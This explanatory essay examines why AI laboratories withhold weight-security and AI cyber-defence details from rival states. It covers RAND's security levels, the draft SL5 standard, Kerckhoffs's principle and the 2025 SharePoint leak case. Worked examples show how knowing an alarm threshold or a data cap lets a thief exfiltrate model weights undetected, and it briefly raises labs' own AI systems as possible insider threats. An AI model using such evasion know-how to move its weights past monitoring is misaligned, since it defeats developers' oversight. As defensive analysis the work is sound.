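# Why model weight security and AI cyber defence research are held back from rival states

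## What is being protected, and what sharing it would reveal

Model weight security means protecting the core files of an advanced AI system from theft. In AI cyber defence research, engineers use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Companies and governments publish some of what they know about both subjects but withhold the rest, especially from rival states. A rival state is one that competes strategically with their own and can mount large intelligence operations against it. For American laboratories that state is mainly China, and for Chinese laboratories it is the United States.

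*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Security knowledge, by contrast, is held back because the state that would receive it is also the attacker it is meant to stop.

### Weights, methods and access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly as it processes huge amounts of text. Anyone with a copy of the final weights can run the model without its developer. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on laboratory defences, that developers kept the weights mostly in data centres, but that some copies were still on researchers' laptops.

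Model weights cost far more to produce than to copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that cost and doesn't have to gather the data or do the research that made the training work. The thief still needs computers to run the model and its architecture (the structure of the network before training, which the weights may reveal). RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

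A stolen copy is still worth less than the whole budget, because it loses value quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend holds, a rival that waits sixteen months can train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power, provided it has kept up with the methods. So the thief mostly gains time. The developer's loss is harder to put a limit on, because nobody can recall a copied file. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart pointed out, which leaves the developer with no say in how people use the model.

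Training methods are an asset in their own right. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A training trick may be a couple of lines of code that somebody can memorise, whereas terabytes of weights have to be copied out over a cable or on a disk. The study lists 44 ways an attacker might get hold of such insights. The experts who took part rated the routes that rely on people as highly feasible even for weak attackers, with casual conversation and conference presentations among the worst. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing people, documents and machines so that few employees have all the information.

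Internal access to the model also needs guarding, even where nobody can copy anything. Most work with a model does not require reading the weights, so a laboratory can make its staff use an interface that answers queries without exposing the file. RAND considers this one reason weights are easier to protect than architecture or training data. But an intruder with the right permissions could still corrupt the training data or the model. Thiergart worried especially about sabotage too gradual to notice at first, and also wanted laboratories to treat their own AI systems as possible insider threats.

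### What defenders know

Knowledge of how to protect these assets varies widely in detail. The rule that employees should reach the weights only through a controlled interface is a design principle, and RAND has published it. A laboratory's configuration is the specific interface it runs, including the hardware and settings. Its monitoring rules determine what behaviour at the interface raises an alarm and who investigates. Its known gaps are the flaws in the interface that its own testers have found but nobody has fixed yet.

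Research on using AI for defence, by contrast, produces a skill that works on anybody's software. Thiergart described an early milestone from May 2025, when someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day vulnerability in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use and that has no fix yet. The search for such a flaw is the same whether the person who finds it then writes a repair or an attack.

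Chinese companies are also working on AI defence. The security firm 360 told the state newspaper Global Times that it now combines more than two decades of security data with specialised AI models to trace intruders (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). 360 would have good reason not to lend that system to an American partner, because anyone who could query it would find out which past intrusions the company had noticed and could infer which it had missed.

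### What a rival would learn

Sharing security methods exposes the sharer in a way that sharing alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, does not. If a Chinese laboratory learns a better alignment method from an American one, its next model may be safer, and the American laboratory's models are as safe as before. Sharing can still help a competitor, since some alignment methods also make a model more useful. But if the same Chinese laboratory, or the intelligence service behind it, learns how the American laboratory guards its weights, those weights become easier to steal.

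Track II dialogues are talks between experts from rival countries who do not formally represent their governments. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, advise participants to discuss only protective measures that would not become easier to bypass if others knew the details. Norms about which AI research to publish meet this condition, because knowing a norm does not help anyone get round it. Guest and Williams suggest that detailed information about how a laboratory secures its weights might not meet it.

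Sharing such information would expose, among other things, the attack surface, which is all the points at which an intruder could enter a system or take data out of it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of inspectors who visit a data centre to certify how much computing power it holds. While counting chips, the inspectors also learn what hardware the operator uses and what security systems it has installed.

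Revealing how a laboratory monitors its network is a separate risk, and even one number can help an intruder. Suppose a laboratory raises an alarm whenever a machine sends more than 10 gigabytes out of the building in a day. An intruder who knows the limit can send nine gigabytes a day and copy a one-terabyte file in under four months without triggering the alarm. RAND counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender because large transfers are easier to spot, but an intruder who knows the alarm rule can avoid much of that difficulty.

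Sharing security details can also reveal unrepaired gaps. If a laboratory tells a partner that one of its servers won't be fixed until March, the partner learns where to attack and how long the opportunity will last. This is the most dangerous information to share while it is fresh, but it becomes nearly worthless once the repair is done, whereas a building's layout or a security team's habits may stay useful to an attacker for years.

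Remarks that give away nothing by themselves are harder to guard against than the disclosure of an obvious secret, such as an alarm threshold, to a foreign delegation. Guest and Williams give the example of participants mentioning that a developer has begun testing its models for a dangerous capability. Listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models are close to having it. They may draw the same conclusion if the developer suddenly tightens its precautions.

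Details of defences can leak in this way too. A job advertisement might name the monitoring software a laboratory uses, a supplier might list the laboratory as a customer for a certain model of server, and an engineer might mention over dinner that the weights moved to a new site in spring. None of these disclosures betrays a secret, but a state that collects all three can buy the same software and servers, build a replica, and practise on it until an attack succeeds without setting off an alarm. The engineer cannot judge whether the remark was harmless, because that depends on what the listener already knows.

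### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues group the risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety into four kinds, without claiming that the list is complete. Some of these risks apply to security work much more than others.

Joint research on securing model weights carries little risk of *advancing the global frontier* of AI capability, because better server security does not make any model more capable. Joint research on AI that finds software flaws does carry this risk, because any progress that helps defenders also advances a capability attackers want.

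Cooperation may also *advance the rival* relative to the leading state. Flaw-finding research carries this risk for the same reason. Ordinary security advice can carry it too, though less obviously, because a Chinese laboratory that adopts good American practice becomes harder for American intelligence to break into. Whether Washington should regret that depends on how much it fears that someone else will steal the Chinese model.

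The main risk is *exposing sensitive information*. Security research often has to study the sensitive material itself, whereas most safety research only comes close to such material and careful researchers can avoid it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a project to estimate the threat that AI-assisted hacking poses to a country's digital infrastructure. Doing this well requires detailed knowledge of the infrastructure, so a serious joint project would mean giving that knowledge to the rival.

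The remaining risk is that cooperation *gives openings for harm*, such as a partner hiding a backdoor, a concealed way in, inside a jointly built tool. This matters a great deal for security software, which often has wide permissions on the machines it protects. For tools that verify compliance with agreements, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code in public and paying outsiders to report flaws. That seems sensible for shared code, but no laboratory could publish its own configuration or a list of its unfixed security flaws.

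The paper says that the specific measures a developer uses to secure model weights "must remain confidential", but that rivals might work together on high-level standards, cryptographic methods for protecting large models, and ways for a third party to check a laboratory's security without seeing the weights. It cites international cryptographic standards as a precedent, since countries agreed on common frameworks while keeping their own implementations private.

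The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. The paper rates shared protocols as low-risk largely because they record what all parties already know, but an exchange confined to common knowledge will not teach either side very much. The recommended areas are not entirely free of danger either. The inspectors who came to count chips were doing verification, which is one of the two areas the paper finds best suited to cooperation.

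### Accusations in both directions

These worries are pressing because the two governments each believe that the other is already breaking in. On 26 August 2026 three American agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cyber National Mission Force, published *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, a warning about a group that calls itself QTFY. It describes platforms that hackers used to hide their location and to target defence, communications and government systems. The NSA, the American signals intelligence service, dates the group to 2018 and lists a scanner for finding flaws in networks among its tools. American court documents allege that the group's customers included China's army and its Ministry of State Security, according to Outlook India's *China Rejects US ‘State-Sponsored Hacking’ Charge, Accuses Washington Of Double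 Standards*.

Early accounts of the charge listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the victims. Two days later the Justice Department revised its statement to say that the high-profile organisations it had named were targets, according to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026). The revision narrows the claim about damage, since a target was not necessarily breached, but it does not change the description of the tools.

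China's Foreign Ministry replied that the American statement lacked evidence, and raised an accusation of its own. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had stolen data from the phones of staff at China's National Time Service Center in 2022, and had later used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks (Fortune, 2025). A Chinese state computer-security centre had earlier blamed the NSA for tens of thousands of attacks (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022).

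One Chinese allegation directly concerns AI laboratories. In the article by Feng, an unnamed expert told Global Times that NightEagle, a group of American origin, steals intelligence from leading Chinese AI and language-model companies, among other targets. An anonymous source in a state newspaper is thin evidence, and the American case gives outsiders more to examine, including court papers and a technical advisory. But a Chinese security chief who believes the allegation has the same reason to withhold information from Americans as an American security chief has to withhold it from Chinese visitors. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models through their outputs. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, and it has not made either side more willing to talk.

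Some people still see room for an exchange. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that a proposed US–China alert system for AI incidents requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not prior strategic trust. Guest and Williams expect that talks on keeping dangerous AI away from third countries would reduce its spread overall, even if a little leaked between the two rivals. Criminals and terrorists threaten laboratories in both countries, but the rival's intelligence service may also want to learn about a defence that stops a criminal gang. Governments and companies have already had to decide several times whether any of this knowledge can pass between the two states without making the rival's next break-in easier, with mixed results.

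## Published security standards and confidential details: RAND's five levels and the SL5 standard

Anyone, including people in Beijing, can download the most detailed guides to protecting model weights. RAND (2024) put its report online for free. In March 2026 a group of security specialists also released a free draft standard for defending a laboratory against the strongest states, and invited outsiders to improve it. Publishing these documents looks careless if knowing how a defence works helps people break it.

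Whether publishing a defence is careless depends on how much the defence relies on secrecy. A limit on how fast data can leave a building slows a thief who has read about it as much as one who hasn't, but a hidden alarm works best on a thief who doesn't know it is there. Most of the measures these documents recommend don't rely on secrecy, and the documents leave out most of the details that do.

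### Five grades of attacker and five of defence

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from RAND's report. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in national security. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, from the interviews and published sources. These range from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They looked for evidence that somebody had used each one on a real system, but made exceptions for some new AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work, and for a few advanced state techniques where several experts reported real cases but could not point to public evidence.

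They also sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The experts then scored the feasibility of each attack vector for each grade, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the intruder closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps. Some experts gave comments or ranges instead of single numbers, so the published scores are rough summaries of where opinion centred, not calculated averages.

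RAND used the scores to build five security levels (SL1 to SL5). It generally put a defence into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attack vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave out defences against those eight.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
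|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, disloyal employees (OC3) | A restricted interface to the weights, decoy machines, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
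| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for the weights, eight independent layers |

The levels give companies and governments a common scale. If a company promises to protect its next model at SL3, a regulator can look up roughly what that involves, and diplomats could use the scale to sort what they are willing to tell a rival. RAND did not intend the levels as a certificate, and its benchmarks for the upper ones are less certain. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

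The experts had less evidence for their OC5 scores, because states hide their best work. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public. A Chinese intelligence officer who reads the scores learns what American experts believe about services like his, which has some value, but he already knows better than they do what his service can break into.

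In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to training methods, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five grades of attacker. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a laboratory first needs a suitable level of protection for its weights and then adds further measures. The two levels don't have to match, so a laboratory that thinks spies mainly want its weights might protect them at the fourth level and its methods at the second. ISL1 and ISL2 are close to good industry practice. ISL4 and ISL5 could mean restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations, and might be impossible to reach without government help.

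The 44 routes by which that study expects training methods to leak would work just as well for stealing knowledge of a laboratory's defences. Like a training trick, a set of alarm rules can fit on one page and be memorised by one engineer. A laboratory that protects its weights at SL4 but lets its security staff talk freely at conferences leaves the details of that protection exposed.

### The draft standard for SL5

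In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn RAND's outline of SL5 into requirements that engineers could build to. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group has about 100 people from laboratories, government and data-centre companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion to spend, and techniques years ahead of anything public. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but don't ask them to adopt it now.

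Their draft contains 43 controls in 10 families and builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many NIST controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to test its protections against data theft. Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of these blanks and add guidance for AI laboratories. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting. A chip maker, for instance, has to know about a security feature before it finishes the design.

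The draft centres on the weight enclave, a group of machines that hold the weights inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single site. It runs only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't experiment freely in it. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave, and anyone who needs to move more must carry it out on encrypted disks. Two people must approve any operation on the weights that the laboratory defines as critical. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it.

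Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge problems they cannot yet solve. Commercial AI chips fall short of the draft's requirements, and their makers don't claim to protect them against physical attack. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. A private company's background checks may not be enough to find a foreign agent. A hostile intelligence service could use these admissions to choose where to attack. Publishing them was still the right decision, because such a service probably knew most of them already and the chip makers who have to close the hardware gap need years of notice.

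The SL5 standard does not give the actual limit on outgoing data, which is the number an attacker would most like to have. Thiergart and colleagues list it among their open questions, and expect each organisation to set its own limit according to the size of its model and the threats it faces. Many of the other missing details are also absent because nobody has settled them. Once a laboratory fills them in, the completed document describes its defences. RAND accepts that laboratories cannot responsibly share some information about their security with outsiders, and one of its SL4 measures is to designate the sensitive details of the system that protects the weights.

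### How far laboratories have come

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. A year later, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Nevo also criticised two companies' published commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, a level that leaves the models vulnerable to criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. On Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

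Those policies date from early 2025, and a public commitment sets only a minimum, so actual practice may have been better. It may also have been worse, since Thiergart said in 2025 that some copies of the weights were still on researchers' laptops, and SL2 requires weights to stay on servers. RAND also noted that much popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, which SL3 rules out.

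Because of these shortfalls, a laboratory at SL2 relies partly on secrecy for now. It has gaps that a state could exploit right away if it knew where they were. A laboratory at SL5 could in principle let a rival read most of its design and still be secure.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Military cipher clerks once faced a version of this problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, published a study of military cryptography with six requirements for a cipher. The best known is that the system must not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and Kerckhoffs wanted a key that correspondents could remember without notes and change whenever they liked. If an army loses a cipher machine, it can change the key much faster than it can replace every other machine.

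The American mathematician Claude Shannon used the same idea in his 1949 theory of secrecy, which assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, since a designer has to expect that the enemy will eventually find out how the system works. Engineers call the opposite approach security through obscurity, where protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the defence works.

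Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers not to rely on keeping a design secret. It doesn't require them to publish the design, though people sometimes read it that way. The NSA classifies some of the ciphers it uses to protect government secrets, which the principle allows. A laboratory can likewise build defences that would still work if their details were exposed, and keep those details confidential.

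Suppose the weights fill one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), and the only cable out of the enclave runs through a device that caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days to get the file out, even knowing the limit, the make of the device and the name of the engineer who installed it. Thiergart and colleagues want such a cap in hardware for this reason, and because, unlike an alarm, it works even if nobody notices the theft.

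Now suppose the laboratory has no cap and relies on the alarm from the earlier example, set at 10 gigabytes a day for each machine. A thief who doesn't know the threshold and copies at full speed sets off the alarm on the first day, but one who knows it can take over 20 machines, send nine gigabytes a day from each, and have the whole terabyte in under six days without triggering it. If the thief also knows that nobody answers alarms for half an hour at night, the threshold hardly matters, because a line that carries 10 gigabits a second moves a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

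The 100-day figure overstates the protection the cap gives, however. RAND points out that a thief can store each weight in four bits, a coarser form that still performs decently, and that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous. It advises laboratories to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the time needed to 10 days or less. RAND's example of a safe limit is far stricter, at under 1 per cent of the weights a year. For a one-terabyte model that means less than 10 gigabytes a year, so stealing even the reduced copy would take more than a decade.

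RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether laboratories could work under limits on how much data can leave. Some thought the limits would barely hinder legitimate work, while others expected them to harm it severely and provide no real protection. A cap also wouldn't protect a training technique only a few lines long, since any limit that allows email would let it through.

Several other defences in the two documents pass Kerckhoffs's test:

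- **Encryption** passes because the key is the only secret. SL2 also includes a hidden text that the laboratory puts in front of every user's prompt and replaces if it gets out, which makes it a sort of key.
- **Signed code** passes because an attacker who knows the rule still can't forge the signature.
- **Random checks** pass because the attacker can't predict them. If reviewers inspect one outgoing transfer in 20, chosen by chance, a thief who needs 100 transfers has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of avoiding every inspection. The thief can know the rate and be no better off, provided the reviewers would recognise stolen weights when they saw them.

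Laboratories might be able to strengthen some of their weaker defences by making them unpredictable, like the random check. An alarm threshold that changes unpredictably every day is more useful after a leak than a fixed one. Decoy machines stop being useful once an intruder knows which ones they are, but the laboratory can move them. RAND wants employees to know that their interactions with the weights are monitored, because knowing this deters misuse. The laboratory tells them about the monitoring without revealing how it works.

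Other details cannot be changed in this way. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Publishing that number does no harm, but a foreign service could use the 20 names to choose whom to bribe or threaten, and a laboratory cannot replace employees the way it replaces a password. It can't easily change its floor plan either, and a flaw fails the test completely until somebody repairs it.

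### When disclosure helps

Kerckhoffs's test is advice for people who build defences. It leaves out the benefits of disclosure, such as when a stranger reads a design and reports a mistake. In a 2004 paper on when disclosure helps security, Peter Swire, an American law professor, distinguished four cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. His names for them appear below with examples from AI laboratories.

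| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | *Public domain*: the fact that a data centre has guards | *Open source*: RAND's levels, the design of a weight enclave |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | *Military*: alarm thresholds, floor plans, names of staff who can copy the weights | *Information sharing*: an unrepaired flaw in software that many laboratories use |

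Swire recommends disclosure in the open-source case and secrecy in the military case. Where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot, he recommends telling the defenders who need to know and trying to keep the information from attackers. In the public-domain case, disclosure makes little difference.

Swire also explained why secrecy protects some systems better than others. A covered pit catches the first person to walk over it, but it soon stops being a secret if attackers can easily return, learn from each failure and tell one another what happened. Commercial software is exposed in this way because anyone can buy a copy and attack it at home for as long as they like. A laboratory's configuration exists in one place, and every failed attempt may alert the people who guard it. Swire's reasoning therefore supports secrecy more strongly for a laboratory than for a firewall maker.

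Common standards weaken that case. If ten laboratories install the same equipment in the same arrangement, a state can buy one set and practise on it. The rule requiring two encryption devices from different manufacturers helps with part of this problem, since a flaw in one product won't expose the link, but a state can still buy both devices.

Swire's model needs adjusting when the recipient is a rival state. Its information-sharing case assumes that someone can tell defenders without telling attackers. An American laboratory that warns a Chinese one about a flaw may be helping a defender, but it must also assume that Chinese intelligence will find out. Selective disclosure then does about as much harm as in the military case. Whether it brings a benefit also depends on politics, because an American official may not count safer Chinese weights as a gain.

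### A standard shared with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues propose shared standards that leave out each laboratory's own security measures. They suggest joint work on cryptographic protocols, third-party checks and interfaces for hardware security modules, provided none of it reveals weaknesses in existing systems.

Cryptographic protocols are the easiest of the three to share, since they follow Kerckhoffs's principle from the start. Bucknall and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have tried using them to protect weights while a model is in use. If Chinese cryptographers find a mistake in such a protocol and publish it, American laboratories gain as much as Chinese ones.

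A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret without releasing it. Today such devices mostly guard encryption keys, and RAND has recommended developing similar ones for AI models. Rivals could agree on the interface, meaning the list of commands the device accepts. The device might accept a prompt and return an answer, but have no command for copying out the weights.

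Writing that list is hard because a command that looks harmless can still be misused. RAND gives the example of a command that reads out a single weight, which a thief could repeat until they had copied the whole model. A public list would let outside researchers look for such commands before anyone built the device. Attackers would look too, but Kerckhoffs and Shannon both argued that designers should assume attackers know how a system works.

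The two sides could agree on the interface and still distrust each other's devices. In the SL5 draft, AI chips accept only firmware (the chip's built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed, and they check the signature with a key built into the hardware at the factory. A Chinese laboratory using American chips would have to trust the American company that holds the signing key. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The most advanced tamper protection is also unavailable. Nevo wants the US government to license such technology to commercial hardware makers, and acknowledges that the government has withheld some of it before.

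Public standards and confidential details are hardest to keep separate when a third party checks security. Part of the check can be automated. Under the SL5 draft, a chip can send a remote checker a signed record of the software it started with, and the checker can confirm that the software is the approved version without seeing any weights. The record does not cover the guards, the staff or a forgotten copy of the weights on a laptop, and RAND insists that strong security on one attack route does not make up for a gap on another.

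A person has to inspect everything else. At SL3, RAND already has laboratories give an elite outside team access to their designs and code, but the laboratories choose the team. An inspector whom a rival trusts would need to see much of the same material. Even the inspector's verdict would reveal something, because a state intelligence service that saw an SL3 certificate would know that its ordinary operations had a fair chance of success.

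The distinction Bucknall and colleagues draw works well for protocols, reasonably well for interfaces, and poorly for checks that go beyond the chip. Some seemingly harmless figures can also help a rival. If laboratories follow the advice to set the cap on outgoing data by the size of the model, a rival who learns the cap can estimate the model's size. The same rival could infer from the 2028 or 2029 target for SL5 that weights will be easier to steal before then.

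A shared standard would also create shared flaws. If American and Chinese laboratories installed modules built to the same specification, a mistake in it would leave every module vulnerable until engineers replaced the faulty part, which might take months. If an American tester found the mistake, warning the Chinese laboratories would help them protect their weights in the meantime, but it would also show Chinese intelligence how to reach the American weights.

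## Microsoft's early vulnerability warnings to Chinese firms, and the 2025 SharePoint attacks

Since 2008, Microsoft has used the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to tell security companies about flaws in its software each month, shortly before it releases the repairs, so that they can protect their customers. Some of those companies are Chinese. In July 2025, hackers began attacking a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, on the same day that members received their last warning about it. Microsoft linked some of the hackers to the Chinese state, and several security experts suspected that a member had leaked the details, though nobody has publicly proved this.

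### How the programme works

Microsoft releases most of its repairs, or patches, on the second Tuesday of the month. Many organisations take days or weeks to install a patch because they have to test it first or can't easily switch off a busy server. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and use it against unpatched computers. A security company with advance notice can protect these organisations until they install the patch by adding a rule to its antivirus software or firewall that recognises and blocks attempts to use the flaw.

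MAPP has around 100 members, and The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted at least 19 Chinese companies among them, including the technology giants Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as well as specialist security firms. China brings in less than 2 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, but a Chinese hospital that runs Windows and buys antivirus software in Beijing benefits from the programme only if the software's maker is a member.

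Members receive technical details of each flaw and occasionally proof-of-concept code, a short program that shows how to exploit the flaw. They can use the code to test whether a new blocking rule works, but a dishonest member could adapt the same code for an attack. Microsoft therefore requires members to sign a non-disclosure agreement and bars companies that make or sell tools for attacking networks. Members must also build their own protections from the warnings and report the results.

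Microsoft gets information in return. In a 2019 post, Microsoft reported that members had sent it 430 vulnerability reports in six months, along with nearly 158 million threat indicators, such as the addresses of malicious websites.

The length of the warning has always been a compromise between giving defenders time to prepare and limiting leaks. At the launch in 2008, Microsoft manager Mike Reavey told SC Magazine that the company wanted to inform defenders "just in time" and limit the chance of a leak (*Microsoft unveils two programs to help customers patch*). Members at first got 24 hours. Microsoft lengthened this to three business days in 2013 so that members could test their rules properly, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013). By 2025 most members got 24 hours, more experienced ones five days, and a small vetted group up to two weeks.

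Microsoft had already had trouble with Chinese members. In 2012 it expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies for disclosing information about a major flaw in Windows. In 2021 it investigated two other Chinese members, which it did not name publicly, after a Chinese group called Hafnium and other state-linked hackers carried out one of the worst breaches in Microsoft's history. The Wire China also reports that Huawei left the programme in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020. Microsoft removed both because of American export controls. Qihoo 360 is the firm that told Global Times about its AI system for tracing intruders.

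### The 2025 attacks

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, won $100,000 for breaking into SharePoint at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. Software makers support such contests because they learn about flaws and can fix them. Microsoft scheduled its patch for 8 July and notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Those dates are 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, which matches MAPP's three lengths of warning. Most members therefore probably heard about the flaw only on 7 July.

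Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) acknowledges that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by that same day. Microsoft released the patch on 8 July, but it did not fully fix the flaw. Large-scale attacks followed on 18 July, when the security firm Eye Security found dozens of infected servers, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). Microsoft released more complete patches a few days later.

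The attackers sent SharePoint a specially written web request that got past the login, then uploaded a small script and copied the server's machine keys, the secret values it uses to check that data is genuine. An intruder with these keys can come back even after the owner installs the patch, so Microsoft told customers to change the keys too. The attacks affected more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, according to TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches*.

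Microsoft blamed the attacks on three groups. It described two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as Chinese state hackers with long records of stealing intellectual property and spying. It had only moderate confidence that the third, Storm-2603, was based in China, and found no link between it and other known Chinese groups. Storm-2603 used the flaw to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The security firm Mandiant connected at least one of the early attackers to China, but told CyberScoop that many others had since begun exploiting the flaw.

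China denied involvement. Bloomberg's *China Says US Exploited Old Microsoft Flaw for Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that on 1 August an association backed by China's internet regulator accused American hackers of using flaws in Microsoft's email software to control a Chinese defence company's servers for nearly a year.

### The evidence for a leak

Dustin Childs works for the Zero Day Initiative, a division of the security company Trend Micro that studies software flaws. "A leak happened here somewhere," he told The Register, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* He pointed to the timing and to the attackers' method, which also got past a patch that Microsoft had not yet released. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because although someone who had seen Microsoft's guidance could have designed an attack to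 avoid the patch, an attack written without inside knowledge might also have avoided it by luck if the patch was too narrow.

The mass attacks of 18 July could have happened without a leak. By then the patch had been public for ten days, and the security firm Code White had announced that it could reproduce the attack. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable suggested that the attackers might have worked out the method themselves, since another researcher had reproduced it with help from Google's Gemini model. That explanation fits the first attempts, on 7 July, less well, because there was no patch to study yet. Those attackers must have found the flaw independently or learned about it from someone who knew. They did have one public clue, since the Berlin contest had shown in May that SharePoint could be broken into.

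If somebody leaked the details, the leak need not have come from a Chinese member, or from any member. Microsoft opened an investigation in July and restricted Chinese access the same month, but gave no findings when it announced the restriction in August. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the restriction appeared to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP information to its hackers. The restriction is weaker evidence than that, because Microsoft had a good reason to impose it even if no member had leaked anything. Chinese law had changed since most of the Chinese members joined.

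### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued rules on software flaws, which took effect that September. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) examines how the rules work. A company doing business in China that discovers a flaw in a product it makes or uses must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Nobody may publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's maker and the ministry, and nobody may publish proof-of-concept code.

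The rules also forbid giving unpublished details of a flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese engineer who finds a flaw in Windows can therefore tell Microsoft, but cannot warn an American company that uses Windows. Regulators enforced the reporting duty in 2021, when they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to report the Log4Shell flaw to them.

The rules require the industry ministry to pass vulnerability reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency centre. CNCERT/CC shares its own database with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, and a contractor for the Chinese army. Intelligence officers therefore have a documented way to get the reports, but outsiders can't see which ones they read, because only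 Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in to the industry ministry's platform.

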